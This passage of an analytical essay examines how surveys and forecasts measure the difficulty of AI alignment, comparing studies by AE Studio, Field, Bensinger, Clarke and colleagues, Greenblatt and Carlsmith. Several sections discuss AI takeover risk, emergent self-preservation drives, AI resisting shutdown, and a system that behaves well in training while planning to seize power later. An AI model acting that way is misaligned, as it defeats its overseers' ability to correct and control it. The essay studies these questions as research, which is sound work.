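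The tractability score is an even poorer measure of the other senses of difficulty. It doesn't measure failure by default, because respondents did not consider what would happen if nobody worked on the sub-area. It doesn't measure the chance of success, which depends on everything that companies, governments and charities will spend. A sub-area that gains little from an extra $10 million may still have excellent prospects. The score also doesn't measure relative difficulty, because respondents scored each sub-area separately, and the people who gave access control 2.75 were probably not the people who gave iterated distillation and amplification 3.22.

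The two statements also set different standards of success. Importance concerns the benefit of resolving a sub-area's core challenges, while tractability requires only measurable progress on them. Multiplying the scores does not give the value of working on a sub-area, because measurable progress need not make a solution more likely. For example, a better test for deception in AI models would help researchers measure how often models deceive people, but would not by itself make them do so less often. Nine of the 15 top-ranked sub-areas concern evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, so the ranking favours finding problems over fixing them.

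O'Brien and colleagues report that 52 of their 53 respondents gave at least one sub-area a score of 4 or more on both statements, and they read this as broad optimism about research opportunities. The scores don't measure optimism about alignment, since a respondent who expects alignment to fail could still think that tests for dangerous capabilities deserve more money. Respondents may also have favoured the subjects they work on, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge but can't check because they collected the answers anonymously.

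### Whether research is on track

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, came closer to asking for the chance of success. They work at AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, and surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024. Respondents rated their agreement with several statements on a five-point scale, including that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most did not agree with that statement, and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree".

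AE Studio later wrote in an open letter that fewer than one in ten of the "top alignment researchers" it surveyed believed that today's methods would solve the core problem before AGI. This claim is stronger than the original statement, because research can be off track now and still succeed later if more people join the field or researchers find better methods. The respondents also doubted that current research covers the full range of plausible approaches, so many may have been judging current projects rather than predicting the outcome.

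Respondents might disagree that research is on track because they think alignment is hard, the field is too small, or AGI is coming soon. Suppose one researcher thinks alignment will take 15 more years at the current pace and expects AGI in ten, while another thinks no amount of research will solve alignment. Both disagree with the statement, but only the first would change her answer if governments delayed AGI by six years. AE Studio's longer account of the results, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, reports that over 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. That fits the first researcher's view well, though the second might also want a pause, and a much longer one. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, so a belief that it was imminent can't explain most of the pessimism.

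The same respondents were fairly hopeful that the field would make significant progress on alignment before AGI, which someone can consistently expect while doubting that the field will solve alignment. AE Studio also asked them what they thought the alignment community as a whole believed. They were significantly more optimistic than they had predicted of one another, or at least not pessimistic. They also wrongly predicted that their colleagues expected AGI within five years. Because specialists can misjudge their own field's opinion, a specialist's remark that "most alignment researchers think" something is weak evidence of what those researchers think.

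AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk. One reader of the results, who had abandoned the survey because it was long and asked for information that seemed irrelevant, suspected that most of those who finished it were junior researchers. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their alignment work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It had promised to donate $40 for each respondent with a current grant for alignment research, and it donated $3,720, which corresponds to 93 people. Most respondents thus seem to have been working researchers, but they were not a random sample of the field, and calling them "top" exaggerates their standing. Their answers are also more than two years old.

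### Whether people could turn AI off

Field (2025) asked safety researchers and other researchers the same questions in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. Of the respondents, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

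Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. None of the statements mentions the difficulty of alignment, but several concern beliefs that affect it. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average score in each group.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
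| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The statement about self-preservation comes closest to describing failure by default. Safety researchers in this sample were not much more likely than their colleagues to expect this unwanted drive, but they were much less confident that people could turn off a system that behaved badly.

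Neither statement measures how difficult alignment is. Someone who expects drives for self-preservation to emerge may also think that developers can easily train them away. Someone who doubts that people can always turn off an AI may be thinking of a system that resists, or of a hospital that can't function without its software. Also, only seven safety researchers seem to have rated the statements, since all nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh.

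Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from safety research. A third had never heard of "the AI alignment problem" or had only heard of it. The share was 58% for scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 63% for instrumental convergence (the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival). Field's abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

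Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence agreed less that people can always turn off an AI (a correlation of −0.30) and less that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23). Familiarity with the alignment problem was almost unrelated to any of these beliefs, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.04. In a sample of this size, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.2.

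Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The reverse is also plausible, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The correlations might also come largely from the seven safety researchers, who knew the terms and almost unanimously rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off. If they scored 2.5 points higher on familiarity than everyone else, and familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, those seven alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18.

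To test whether reading changes people's views, Field gave each respondent one of four texts. One was Russell's argument about alignment, and another was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading, and their views barely changed. They found Russell's text the most convincing, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. This is mild evidence that a short passage does little to shift survey answers. However, only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Also, none of the statements was about how hard alignment is.

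### Shared terms and disputed meanings

Specialists share more vocabulary than other researchers do. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that the researcher Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers and found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment. A question that uses the term without explaining it may be meaningless to the rest, which is a good reason for AI Impacts to use Russell's passage instead. Specialists already know the term, and many also know Olah's scale, whose levels include Apollo and P versus NP. A survey could ask them to place alignment on that scale and get answers about effort that would be hard to get from anyone else.

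Even specialists who know the same terms do not always mean the same thing by them. When AE Studio asked respondents whether alignment is fundamentally about controlling AI or coexisting with it, opinions differed. A specialist quoted in Transformer calls alignment "much easier than expected" because researchers can fail many times and learn from it. That specialist is comparing alignment with earlier expectations, while the AI Impacts survey compares it with other problems in AI, so alignment can be "easier" in the first sense and "harder" in the second.

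*Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a set of short online polls, went first to a panel of 15 people that included the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo. One reader objected that his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions. He recommended making each question precise enough for Metaculus, a forecasting site that requires clear rules for settling questions, but admitted that fewer people would then take part. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) instead used semi-structured interviews with 17 safety experts, partly in the hope of capturing ideas too vague or intuitive for a survey. Interviewers can ask what each person means, but a sample of 17 is too small to show how common a view is.

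### Comparing specialists with other researchers

Safety specialists are a self-selected group, so their views can differ from those of other researchers for reasons besides greater knowledge of alignment. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 machine learning researchers think alignment is a serious problem, and that 10% of them move into safety research, compared with 0.5% of the other 800. The field then has 24 specialists, of whom 20, or 83%, consider the problem serious, compared with 20% of the original group, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

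Selection probably has a different effect on opinions about difficulty. People who think alignment will be solved without dedicated work have little reason to work on it, and people who think it impossible may campaign for a ban on advanced AI instead. The field would then mostly attract people who think the problem is hard enough to need their work but not too hard for it to help. If so, its members would be more worried than other researchers but wouldn't necessarily expect a solution to take more effort.

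For an essay contest, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* by Bates surveyed 42 people in online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. The experts and non-experts gave similar answers about the difficulty of alignment, but the experts thought catastrophe much more likely. On average, the experts gave a 75.6% probability that aligned AI will at first be "much harder" to build than misaligned AI that still seems attractive to deploy. The overall average was 72.8%, which implies about 71% for the non-experts. For the probability that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, the experts' average was 39.1% and the overall average was 23.2%, which implies about 15% for the non-experts. Of the steps towards catastrophe, the two groups differed most on whether such a system could go on to disempower humanity.

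Bates attributes the experts' greater worry to selection, since people who find AI very worrying are the most likely to become experts on it. The survey can't confirm this, because all the respondents came from communities already interested in the subject. Bates also admits that the respondents clearly had different ideas of what "alignment" meant.

When two groups give different answers to the same question, the gap could come from knowledge, selection, or different readings of the words. If the questions also differ, the gap may not reflect any disagreement. General researchers call alignment harder than other problems in AI, and alignment researchers say that the field is not on track to solve it. The first answer is a ranking and the second depends partly on when AGI arrives, so the two groups don't necessarily agree. Nearly all of O'Brien's respondents were enthusiastic about at least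 one line of research, but this doesn't show that specialists are more hopeful about alignment than the general researchers who find it hard. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of safety researchers. One reader found their estimates notably higher than most others but warned that the questions differed.

Surveys that ask two groups different questions can still show a real gap in optimism if one claim implies the other. Suppose 50% of specialists agree that researchers will solve alignment before AGI, and 30% of general researchers agree that the field will make significant progress by then. Anyone who expects a solution should also expect significant progress, so at least 50% of the specialists should agree with the weaker claim, at least 20 percentage points more than among general researchers. If instead 30% of specialists expected a solution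 and 50% of general researchers expected significant progress, the results would not show which group was more optimistic.

Even if both groups answered the same question about relative difficulty, they would draw on different knowledge. Field found that safety researchers knew slightly less than their colleagues about ordinary machine learning, especially its more technical topics. Specialists may therefore know alignment well and the other problems only in outline, the reverse of most respondents in the AI Impacts survey. Surveys could reduce this mismatch by asking for comparisons only from people who have worked on both.

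## Forecasts of catastrophe with and without safety work

A respondent needs to know both fields to compare alignment with robotics, but only alignment to forecast how likely a catastrophe is with and without safety work. Her forecast without safety work estimates the chance of failure by default, and her forecast with it estimates the chance of failure despite that work. The gap between the two shows how much difference she thinks the work makes.

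A single forecast does not show that gap. The imagined researcher and her colleague, who thinks research makes no difference, each put the chance of success at about 90%. If asked for forecasts with and without safety work, she would put the risk of failure at 9% with the effort she expects and 90% without the work, while he would put it at 10% in both cases.

### Two questions on LessWrong

In November 2020, the forum LessWrong published a set of questions about AGI and let readers assign probabilities to them. One was whether AGI will cause an existential catastrophe, defined, following the philosopher Toby Ord, as extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Another was whether AGI will cause such a catastrophe without further intervention from the existing alignment research community. For this second question, forecasters had to imagine that everyone in that community,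 including the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, stopped working on safety that day, with no restriction on anyone else.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered 53% to the first question and 93% to the second. To see what his answers imply, imagine 100 equally likely futures. AGI causes a catastrophe in 93 of them if the community stops work, and in 53 if it carries on. If the community's work never causes a catastrophe itself, the 53 are all among the 93, and the work averts the other 40:

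(93 − 53) / 93 = 0.43

So if the world is otherwise certain to fail, Kokotajlo's answers give the existing community about a 43% chance of saving it.

The assumption that safety work never backfires is doubtful, since a technique like RLHF also makes AI more useful and might speed up its development. In Kokotajlo's case this matters little. Only seven of the 100 futures are safe without the community, so its work can turn at most seven safe futures into catastrophes. It would then have to avert 47 of the 93 catastrophes, or 51%, for the total to be 53. His answers therefore imply that the community averts between 43% and 51% of catastrophes. A forecaster who answered 25% with the community's work and 30% without it would leave a much wider range. The community might avert five of the 30 catastrophes and cause none or, at the far extreme, avert all 30 and cause 25 new ones.

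Even 43% is a lot of credit for one small community. If all its members stopped work, AI companies would probably hire other people to do some of it, because they need systems that follow instructions, and academics might take up the abandoned problems. A forecaster who expects more of this replacement should estimate a lower risk without the community, and so give the community less credit. Someone with figures like Kokotajlo's could answer that the replacements would arrive too late, or would work only on problems that affect sales. This disagreement would be about how companies and academics behave, and the two sides might still agree about how difficult alignment is.

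### What "without the community" leaves in place

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, first took "without the community" to mean a world in which nobody cares about safety. He revised his answer after realising that the question removed only the people already in the field. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, also revised his figure after rereading the question. Both men knew the subject well and had the definitions in front of them. Other forecasters may have made the same mistake without noticing it, and nobody could tell from their answers.

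On Habryka's first reading, the question is about the chance of failure if nobody makes any effort. As written, it is about the chance of success without the existing safety community, which depends on how much everybody else would do. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% if nobody cares about safety, 25% if the existing community stops but companies and newcomers do what they can, and 20% if the community carries on. With these same beliefs, she would answer 60% and 20% on the first reading, implying that the community averts two thirds of the catastrophes, but 25% and 20% on the second, implying that it averts one fifth.

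A third reading is also easy to adopt. A forecaster who takes "the alignment community" to mean people who write on forums may assume that the companies' safety teams would still be working without it. Her estimate of the risk without the community would then be lower still, because those teams developed much of what later became standard practice.

### The same comparison in a larger survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked more people a similar pair of questions in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. Respondents estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and the probability if people who hold the ideas of effective altruism, longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future) or the "rationality" movement around LessWrong did no further work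 on safety and governance and gave no further money to them.

| | With their work | Without their work |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23% | 32% |
| Median | 10% | 25% |

If the same people answered both questions, the means imply that this work averts 9 of every 32 catastrophes, or 28%. The medians seem to imply 60%, but subtracting one median from another can mislead. For example, if three respondents put the risk at 10%, 25% and 90% without the work, and at 5%, 10% and 85% with it, the median falls by 15 points, although two of them think the work lowers the risk by only 5 points.

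The survey asked respondents to assume that nothing else important had changed, including beliefs about how serious or tractable the risk is. This was useful because the most likely reason for safety researchers to stop their work is that somebody has solved the problem. A respondent who imagined that would estimate a lower risk without their work than with it.

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, "catastrophe" covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented, had someone built one. The survey team had intended to include such cases, but one respondent remembered being unsure about them, and the team conceded that the instructions weren't clear.

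Even among the clearer cases, many are not failures of alignment. When Clarke and colleagues asked what would have gone wrong if AI did cause an existential catastrophe, the median respondent gave a total of 50% to three scenarios in which AI systems pursue goals that people don't share. The rest went to war, deliberate misuse and other scenarios. Respondents' median confidence in these estimates was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. So the 32% covers all the ways AI might ruin the future, and failure by default accounts for perhaps half of it.

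### Bensinger's two questions

Rob Bensinger dealt with this problem by naming a cause in each question. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and describes the survey in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. Respondents estimated the probability that the future's total value will be "drastically less than it could have been", for two different reasons:

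- **Question 1:** because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research"
- **Question 2:** because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended"

In explanatory notes, Bensinger asked respondents to answer the first question by comparing our future with that of a very similar world that makes a huge effort on technical safety, rather than one that is simply given a perfect program. His example of such an effort was 10,000 top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, who work together for 200 subjective years before anyone builds AGI. He included the second question because someone might expect misaligned AI to ruin the future even after such an effort, and would then give a lower answer to the first question than to the second.

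The survey went to roughly 117 people in May 2021, and 44 replied. They came from MIRI, OpenAI (including people who had recently left), the funder Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Bensinger also sent it to people at DeepMind, but no respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation.

The mean answers were about 30% to the first question and 40% to the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Individual answers ranged from 2% to 98% on both questions. Of the 43 people who gave a single figure for each question, 29 gave a lower figure for the first question than for the second, nine gave the same figure for both, and five gave a higher figure for the first.

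Before the survey, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% probability to a claim much like the first question. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, only 11 (58%) did so. The anonymised answers show that another five gave exactly 10%, so he would have been right if he had predicted "10% or more", with 16 of 19 (84%). People favour round numbers, so setting a threshold at one can decide whether a forecast about opinions looks accurate.

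Bensinger's results are also hard to reconcile with those of Clarke and colleagues, whose respondents put the risk of existential catastrophe from all AI-related causes at 23% on average. Bensinger's respondents put the risk from misaligned AI at 40%, though it is only one of those causes. His sample included more people from MIRI, five of the 27 who told him where they worked, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. Those five averaged 80% on the question about misaligned AI. But even without them and everyone who gave no affiliation, the average was 28%, still above 23%.

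The answer format may explain some of the remaining gap. Clarke and colleagues had respondents choose from a list of probabilities with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger let people write in any number. His respondents may also have known that he considers the risk high. Little evidence supports these explanations, because nobody gave the two versions to random halves of one group.

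### How respondents read the questions

Many of Bensinger's respondents commented on how they had understood the questions, and four also estimated what they would have answered under a different interpretation.

| Question | Reading the respondent used | Answer | Alternative reading | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers hand over a blueprint, which the builders of AGI may ignore | 15% | The researchers build the AGI themselves | About 30% |
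| 2 | Includes futures in which nobody develops advanced AI | 50% | The most plausible narrow reading | About 15% |
| 2 | AI does things that are bad for the future as a whole | 56% | AI literally fails to do what its deployers intended | About 38% |
| 2 | Deaths caused by deployers who didn't care what happened count as unintended | 96% | They don't count | About 85% |

All four changes are larger than the 10-point gap between the average answers to the two questions. In the first change, the respondent gives a higher figure for a world in which the careful researchers also build the AGI, despite being more hopeful about that world. The more a huge research effort would achieve, the more of the risk in our own world comes from not making that effort, so a low answer to the first question doesn't mean optimism.

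Respondents also disagreed about what counts as technical research. One left out work on deploying AI systems, and so answered 20% to the first question and 50% to the second. Another counted failures to apply the research, and answered 68% and 63%. A third considered technical research necessary but far from sufficient, and answered 20% and 90%. A fourth answered 60% to the first question, but would have gone higher if "technical" included philosophy and social science. A fifth thought a truly massive research effort might even fix failures of coordination between people, such as those that lead to nuclear war, and so answered 10% and 5%.

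The phrase "drastically less" was also ambiguous. One respondent couldn't tell whether it covered a wonderful future that might have been far better, or only disasters, and gave an answer between what the two readings would give. In the discussion afterwards, Bensinger said he would count the loss of a tenth of the future's potential as an existential catastrophe, whereas Ord's definition requires the loss of most of it. Two people could agree about everything that will happen and still give different answers because they have different standards for failure.

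One reader suspected that some respondents with the highest figures may have made a more basic mistake, estimating how likely a drastic loss is *if* AI is misaligned. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of misalignment, and a 90% chance that it ruins the future if it happens, should answer 45%, but would answer 90% if they made this mistake. Another reader replied that at least one person in the field does hold such extreme views. Both readers could be right about different respondents.

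### Why neither answer measures difficulty

The answer to Bensinger's first question does not always rise as alignment gets harder. According to his note, it is the chance that our future goes badly but would not have with a huge research effort. If more research never does harm, that is the risk in our world minus the risk in a world with that effort. In the invented figures below, misaligned AI is the only danger, so the risk in our world is also the answer to the second question.

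| Alignment is | Risk with the expected effort (question 2) | Risk with a huge effort | Difference (question 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| Hard but solvable | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Nearly impossible | 95% | 90% | 5% |

An answer of 4% or 5% to the first question could therefore come from someone who thinks alignment is easy or from someone who thinks it is hopeless, since neither would blame a catastrophe on a lack of research. One respondent, who answered 26% and 66%, explained the gap by saying that developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, that aligned systems might always be less capable and so lose out to competitors, or that alignment might be impossible.

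The first answer also changes with the amount of research a respondent expects. Suppose governments announce a large safety programme, and the respondent in the middle row of the table thinks it will cut the risk in our world from 60% to 15%. Her answer to the first question drops from 50% to 5%, although she still thinks alignment needs as much work as before.

Answers to the second question are better evidence of pessimism about alignment, but they also depend on what happens after companies deploy their systems. Suppose two respondents both think there is a 50% chance that the first very capable systems will be misaligned. One expects that in nine cases out of ten the companies would notice and shut the systems down before they did lasting harm, so she answers 5%. The other expects this in two cases out of ten, so he answers 40%. They disagree about monitoring, corporate caution and the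 ability of AI systems to resist. The groups in Field's survey disagreed in a similar way when he asked whether people can always turn AI off.

One respondent answered 10% to the first question and 12% to the second because the people who build AGI might not follow the advice of those who had solved the technical problems. If a dictator ruined the future with an AI that did exactly what he wanted, that would not count toward the second answer, because the AI would be aligned with the person deploying it. Joe Carlsmith's premise about difficulty instead compares how hard it is to build aligned systems with how hard it is to build misaligned ones.

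### More than two levels of effort

Respondents might disagree about what "no safety work" or "a huge effort" means, and describing several levels of effort would reduce that problem. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five. Plan A involves the most effort. In Plan D, a company has little interest in the problem and leaves it to a small internal team with limited computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk that AI takes over range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

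The 75% is close to a pure estimate of failure by default, and the drop to 7% means that Greenblatt thinks enough effort could remove about nine tenths of the risk. Neither figure is his forecast of what will happen, which also depends on how likely each plan is. If there were only these two plans and Plan E had an 80% chance, the overall risk would be 61%:

(0.8 × 75%) + (0.2 × 7%) = 61.4%

With the chances reversed, the probability of success would be about 21%. Both calculations use the same estimates for the two plans, so the whole difference comes from politics.

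Estimates like these also need the precaution that Clarke and colleagues took. Governments may be most likely to adopt something like Plan A after a frightening accident, which would itself be evidence that alignment is hard. The risk in worlds that adopt Plan A could therefore be higher than the risk our world would face if it adopted the plan tomorrow, so forecasters need to know which of the two to estimate.

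*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* records Yudkowsky's complaint about people exchanging single probabilities of doom, which he compares to exchanging made-up dates for the arrival of AI. He suggests they ask instead, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" The answer is a level of effort rather than a probability, so it comes closer to measuring effort required than any of the forecasts above. But a policy can prevent extinction without solving alignment. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible and someone who thinks it would take fifty years might both name a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

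One reader objected that people in AI safety talk too much about eliminating risks and too little about reducing them. Anyone answering Yudkowsky's question does have to decide how much remaining risk "prevent" allows. By Greenblatt's estimates, Plan A is enough for someone who accepts a 10% risk of takeover, but none of the five plans is enough for someone who accepts only 5%.

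## Forecasts of a defined claim about difficulty

One way to reduce these ambiguities is to define "hard" as a full claim and ask people how likely it is to be true. Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on whether power-seeking AI systems are an existential risk. He divided the argument into six premises, including one about the difficulty of alignment, and gave each a probability. Reviewers of the report also estimated these probabilities, and in 2023 so did a group of superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

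### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties, which Carlsmith calls advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness (APS). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some task that brings significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives. It also has a reasonably accurate picture of what would follow from gaining power over people.

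The premises are that, by 2070:

1. **Timelines:** people will be able to build APS systems at a feasible cost.
2. **Incentives:** they will have strong incentives to do so.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** aligned APS systems will be "much harder" to develop than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures:** some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion in total.
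5. **Disempowerment:** this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe:** that loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying all six gives the chance that the whole argument holds:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. He called his estimates highly unstable and gave low and high figures of 0.1% and 40% for the total.

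### What the difficulty premise compares

In Carlsmith's full wording, an aligned system is one that would be "practically PS-aligned if deployed", where PS stands for power-seeking. Such a system does not seek power in unintended ways on any input it actually receives. The alternative is a system that would be "practically PS-misaligned if deployed" but is "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway", whether or not the people in charge know about the misalignment.

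Carlsmith's difficulty premise compares how hard it is to build a system well with how hard it is to build the same kind of system badly, whereas AI Impacts asked researchers to compare alignment with other problems in AI. For example, his report notes that a plane that can fly at all is easier to build than one that flies safely in many conditions. That is still true now that airliners rarely crash. Someone could therefore be certain of the premise and still expect companies to do the extra work.

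The premise could also be false even if alignment took enormous effort. Suppose an easy test exposes misaligned systems, and no company wants a system that fails it. A misaligned system would then have to pass the test to be attractive, and building one that passes might be as hard as building an aligned one. The premise therefore depends partly on how easily people can detect misalignment.

"Much harder" also has no unit. If an attractive but misaligned system costs $10 billion to build and an aligned one costs $11 billion, a respondent who thinks in ratios will call the aligned system slightly harder to build, while another may call it much harder because it costs an extra $1 billion.

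Under this standard, a single unintended attempt to gain power is enough to make a system misaligned, but only its behavior on the inputs it actually receives counts. A system that would steal money if it ran a bank can still be practically aligned if nobody ever puts it in charge of one.

Carlsmith's 40% is conditional on people being able to build APS systems and having strong incentives to do so. His probability that both conditions hold and that alignment is much harder is 21% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40).

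### The superforecasters' estimates

Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, had a group of them review the report and answer nearly the same questions as its other reviewers. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the exercise. The superforecasters first worked alone, then discussed and challenged each other's estimates on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. The table shows the median of their final forecasts beside Carlsmith's, with the running product of the premises' probabilities.

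| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters' product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' own estimate for the whole argument was 1%, against Carlsmith's 5%. Yet they gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than he did, and thought all three were twice as likely to be true together. They gave a lower probability to high-impact failures, and including that premise brings the product to 10% for them and 14% for Carlsmith. Most of the remaining gap comes from disempowerment, to which Carlsmith gave a probability eight times as high.

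Even if the superforecasters had been certain that alignment would be much harder, the product of their six probabilities would have risen only from 0.2% to 0.4%. Multiplying the probabilities of the last three premises gives the chance of catastrophe if alignment is much harder, which is about 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

Someone who expects alignment to be much harder can still be this calm about the result for several reasons. Companies might do the harder work, as aircraft makers do, or decline to deploy systems they can't trust. Early failures might alert people while the damage is still small. AI systems might also do great harm without being able to take control of the world.

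The 11 sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gave reasons of this kind. Nine of them were superforecasters. One sceptic wrote that AI experts underestimate "the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails", and others stressed how many things would have to go wrong. The research team chose the sceptics for their low estimates of the risk, so they are not a representative sample of superforecasters.

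Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree on the last premise partly over ethics. Carlsmith said that whether a permanent loss of human power counts as an existential catastrophe is largely a philosophical question, so he was less inclined to defer to them on it. Overall, he moved his estimates only slightly towards theirs, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their forecasts on long-term questions, where their record is less proven.

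### How respondents read "much harder"

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* explains in a footnote what its probabilities mean. Calling an event less than 10% likely means you would rather win a prize if a ten-sided die lands on a given number than win the same prize if the event happens. But the form doesn't specify how much harder "much harder" is, and it calls its own claims "imprecisely operationalized".

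One reviewer gave the difficulty premise a 15% probability and considered it their most important disagreement with Carlsmith. The reviewer was unsure what counted as misaligned, since some unintended power-seeking might be fairly harmless, and assumed the term covered only power-seeking of some minimum seriousness.

The reviewer's main argument was about which failures come naturally to a technology. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it. Trousers could explode if somebody filled the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers leads to that. The reviewer thought it was an open question where AI that is very unlikely to kill everyone falls between a plane that is very unlikely to crash and trousers that are very unlikely to explode. Carlsmith liked the example and agreed that the outlook would be much better if power-seeking were not a natural failure for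 APS systems.

This argument is about failure by default, but Carlsmith's premise is about relative difficulty. The two often go together, because if ordinary development produces aligned systems, aligned systems are no harder to build. But the imagined researcher, who thinks a modest effort would nearly always prevent misalignment, should answer "yes" to a question about failure by default and probably "no" to the premise.

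The reviewer also distinguished power-seeking from other kinds of misalignment. In the reviewer's example, developers train a system never to hurt people and never to use fire exits, but the training environment contains only one fire exit. The system might learn to avoid violence everywhere but to avoid only that one door. It would be misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith found the example useful and accepted that he needed to be clearer about such cases. A respondent who overlooked the "PS" in the premise would count this system as a failure and might give the premise a much higher probability than the reviewer did.

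The reviewer also gave the example of a couch potato who plays video games most days. This person can make plans and understands what power is, but shows no interest in taking over the world, so perhaps an equally harmless AI would not be difficult to build. Carlsmith replied that the AI would also have to outperform people at tasks such as science and military strategy. An objective that is harmless in a lazy person might be dangerous in a system with far greater abilities. He conceded that some excellent scientists resemble couch potatoes in many respects.

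They also disagreed about training. The reviewer thought that a system whose trainers consistently penalised violence was unlikely to conquer the world, because it would first have to pass through many visibly bad stages. Carlsmith was more worried about a system that behaves well during training because it plans to gain power later. Its trainers would then be rewarding the hidden plan along with the good behaviour.

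How a respondent reads "misaligned" can shift probability from one premise to another without changing the total. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that aligned systems will be much harder to build if any unintended power-seeking counts as misalignment, but a 15% chance if only serious power-seeking counts. She also thinks that serious power-seeking would cause a trillion dollars of damage two times out of three, and that mild power-seeking never would.

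| Reading of "misaligned" | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended power-seeking | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| Only serious power-seeking | 15% | 67% | 10% |

Her beliefs are the same in both rows. The superforecasters' figures for these two premises, 58% and 25%, resemble the top row, and the reviewer's, 15% and 50%, are closer to the bottom one. Different readings of "misaligned" might therefore explain part of the gap. The superforecasters may instead have read the premise as the reviewer did and found it more plausible, and their median forecasts are consistent with both explanations.

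Some superforecasters had trouble with the definitions. One gave two forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged them. As a group, the superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070, but AGI only 40% when Good Judgment also asked about it. Carlsmith noted that these answers don't contradict each other because the two thresholds differ, but he questioned whether the difference justifies so large a gap.

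Bates's respondents gave an average probability of about 73% to a similar claim, that aligned AI will "at first" be much harder to build. Estimates of roughly the same claim range from 15% to 73%. People who give the same probability could also reach very different conclusions about the danger, as the superforecasters' low total shows.

### Whether multiplying premises biases the total

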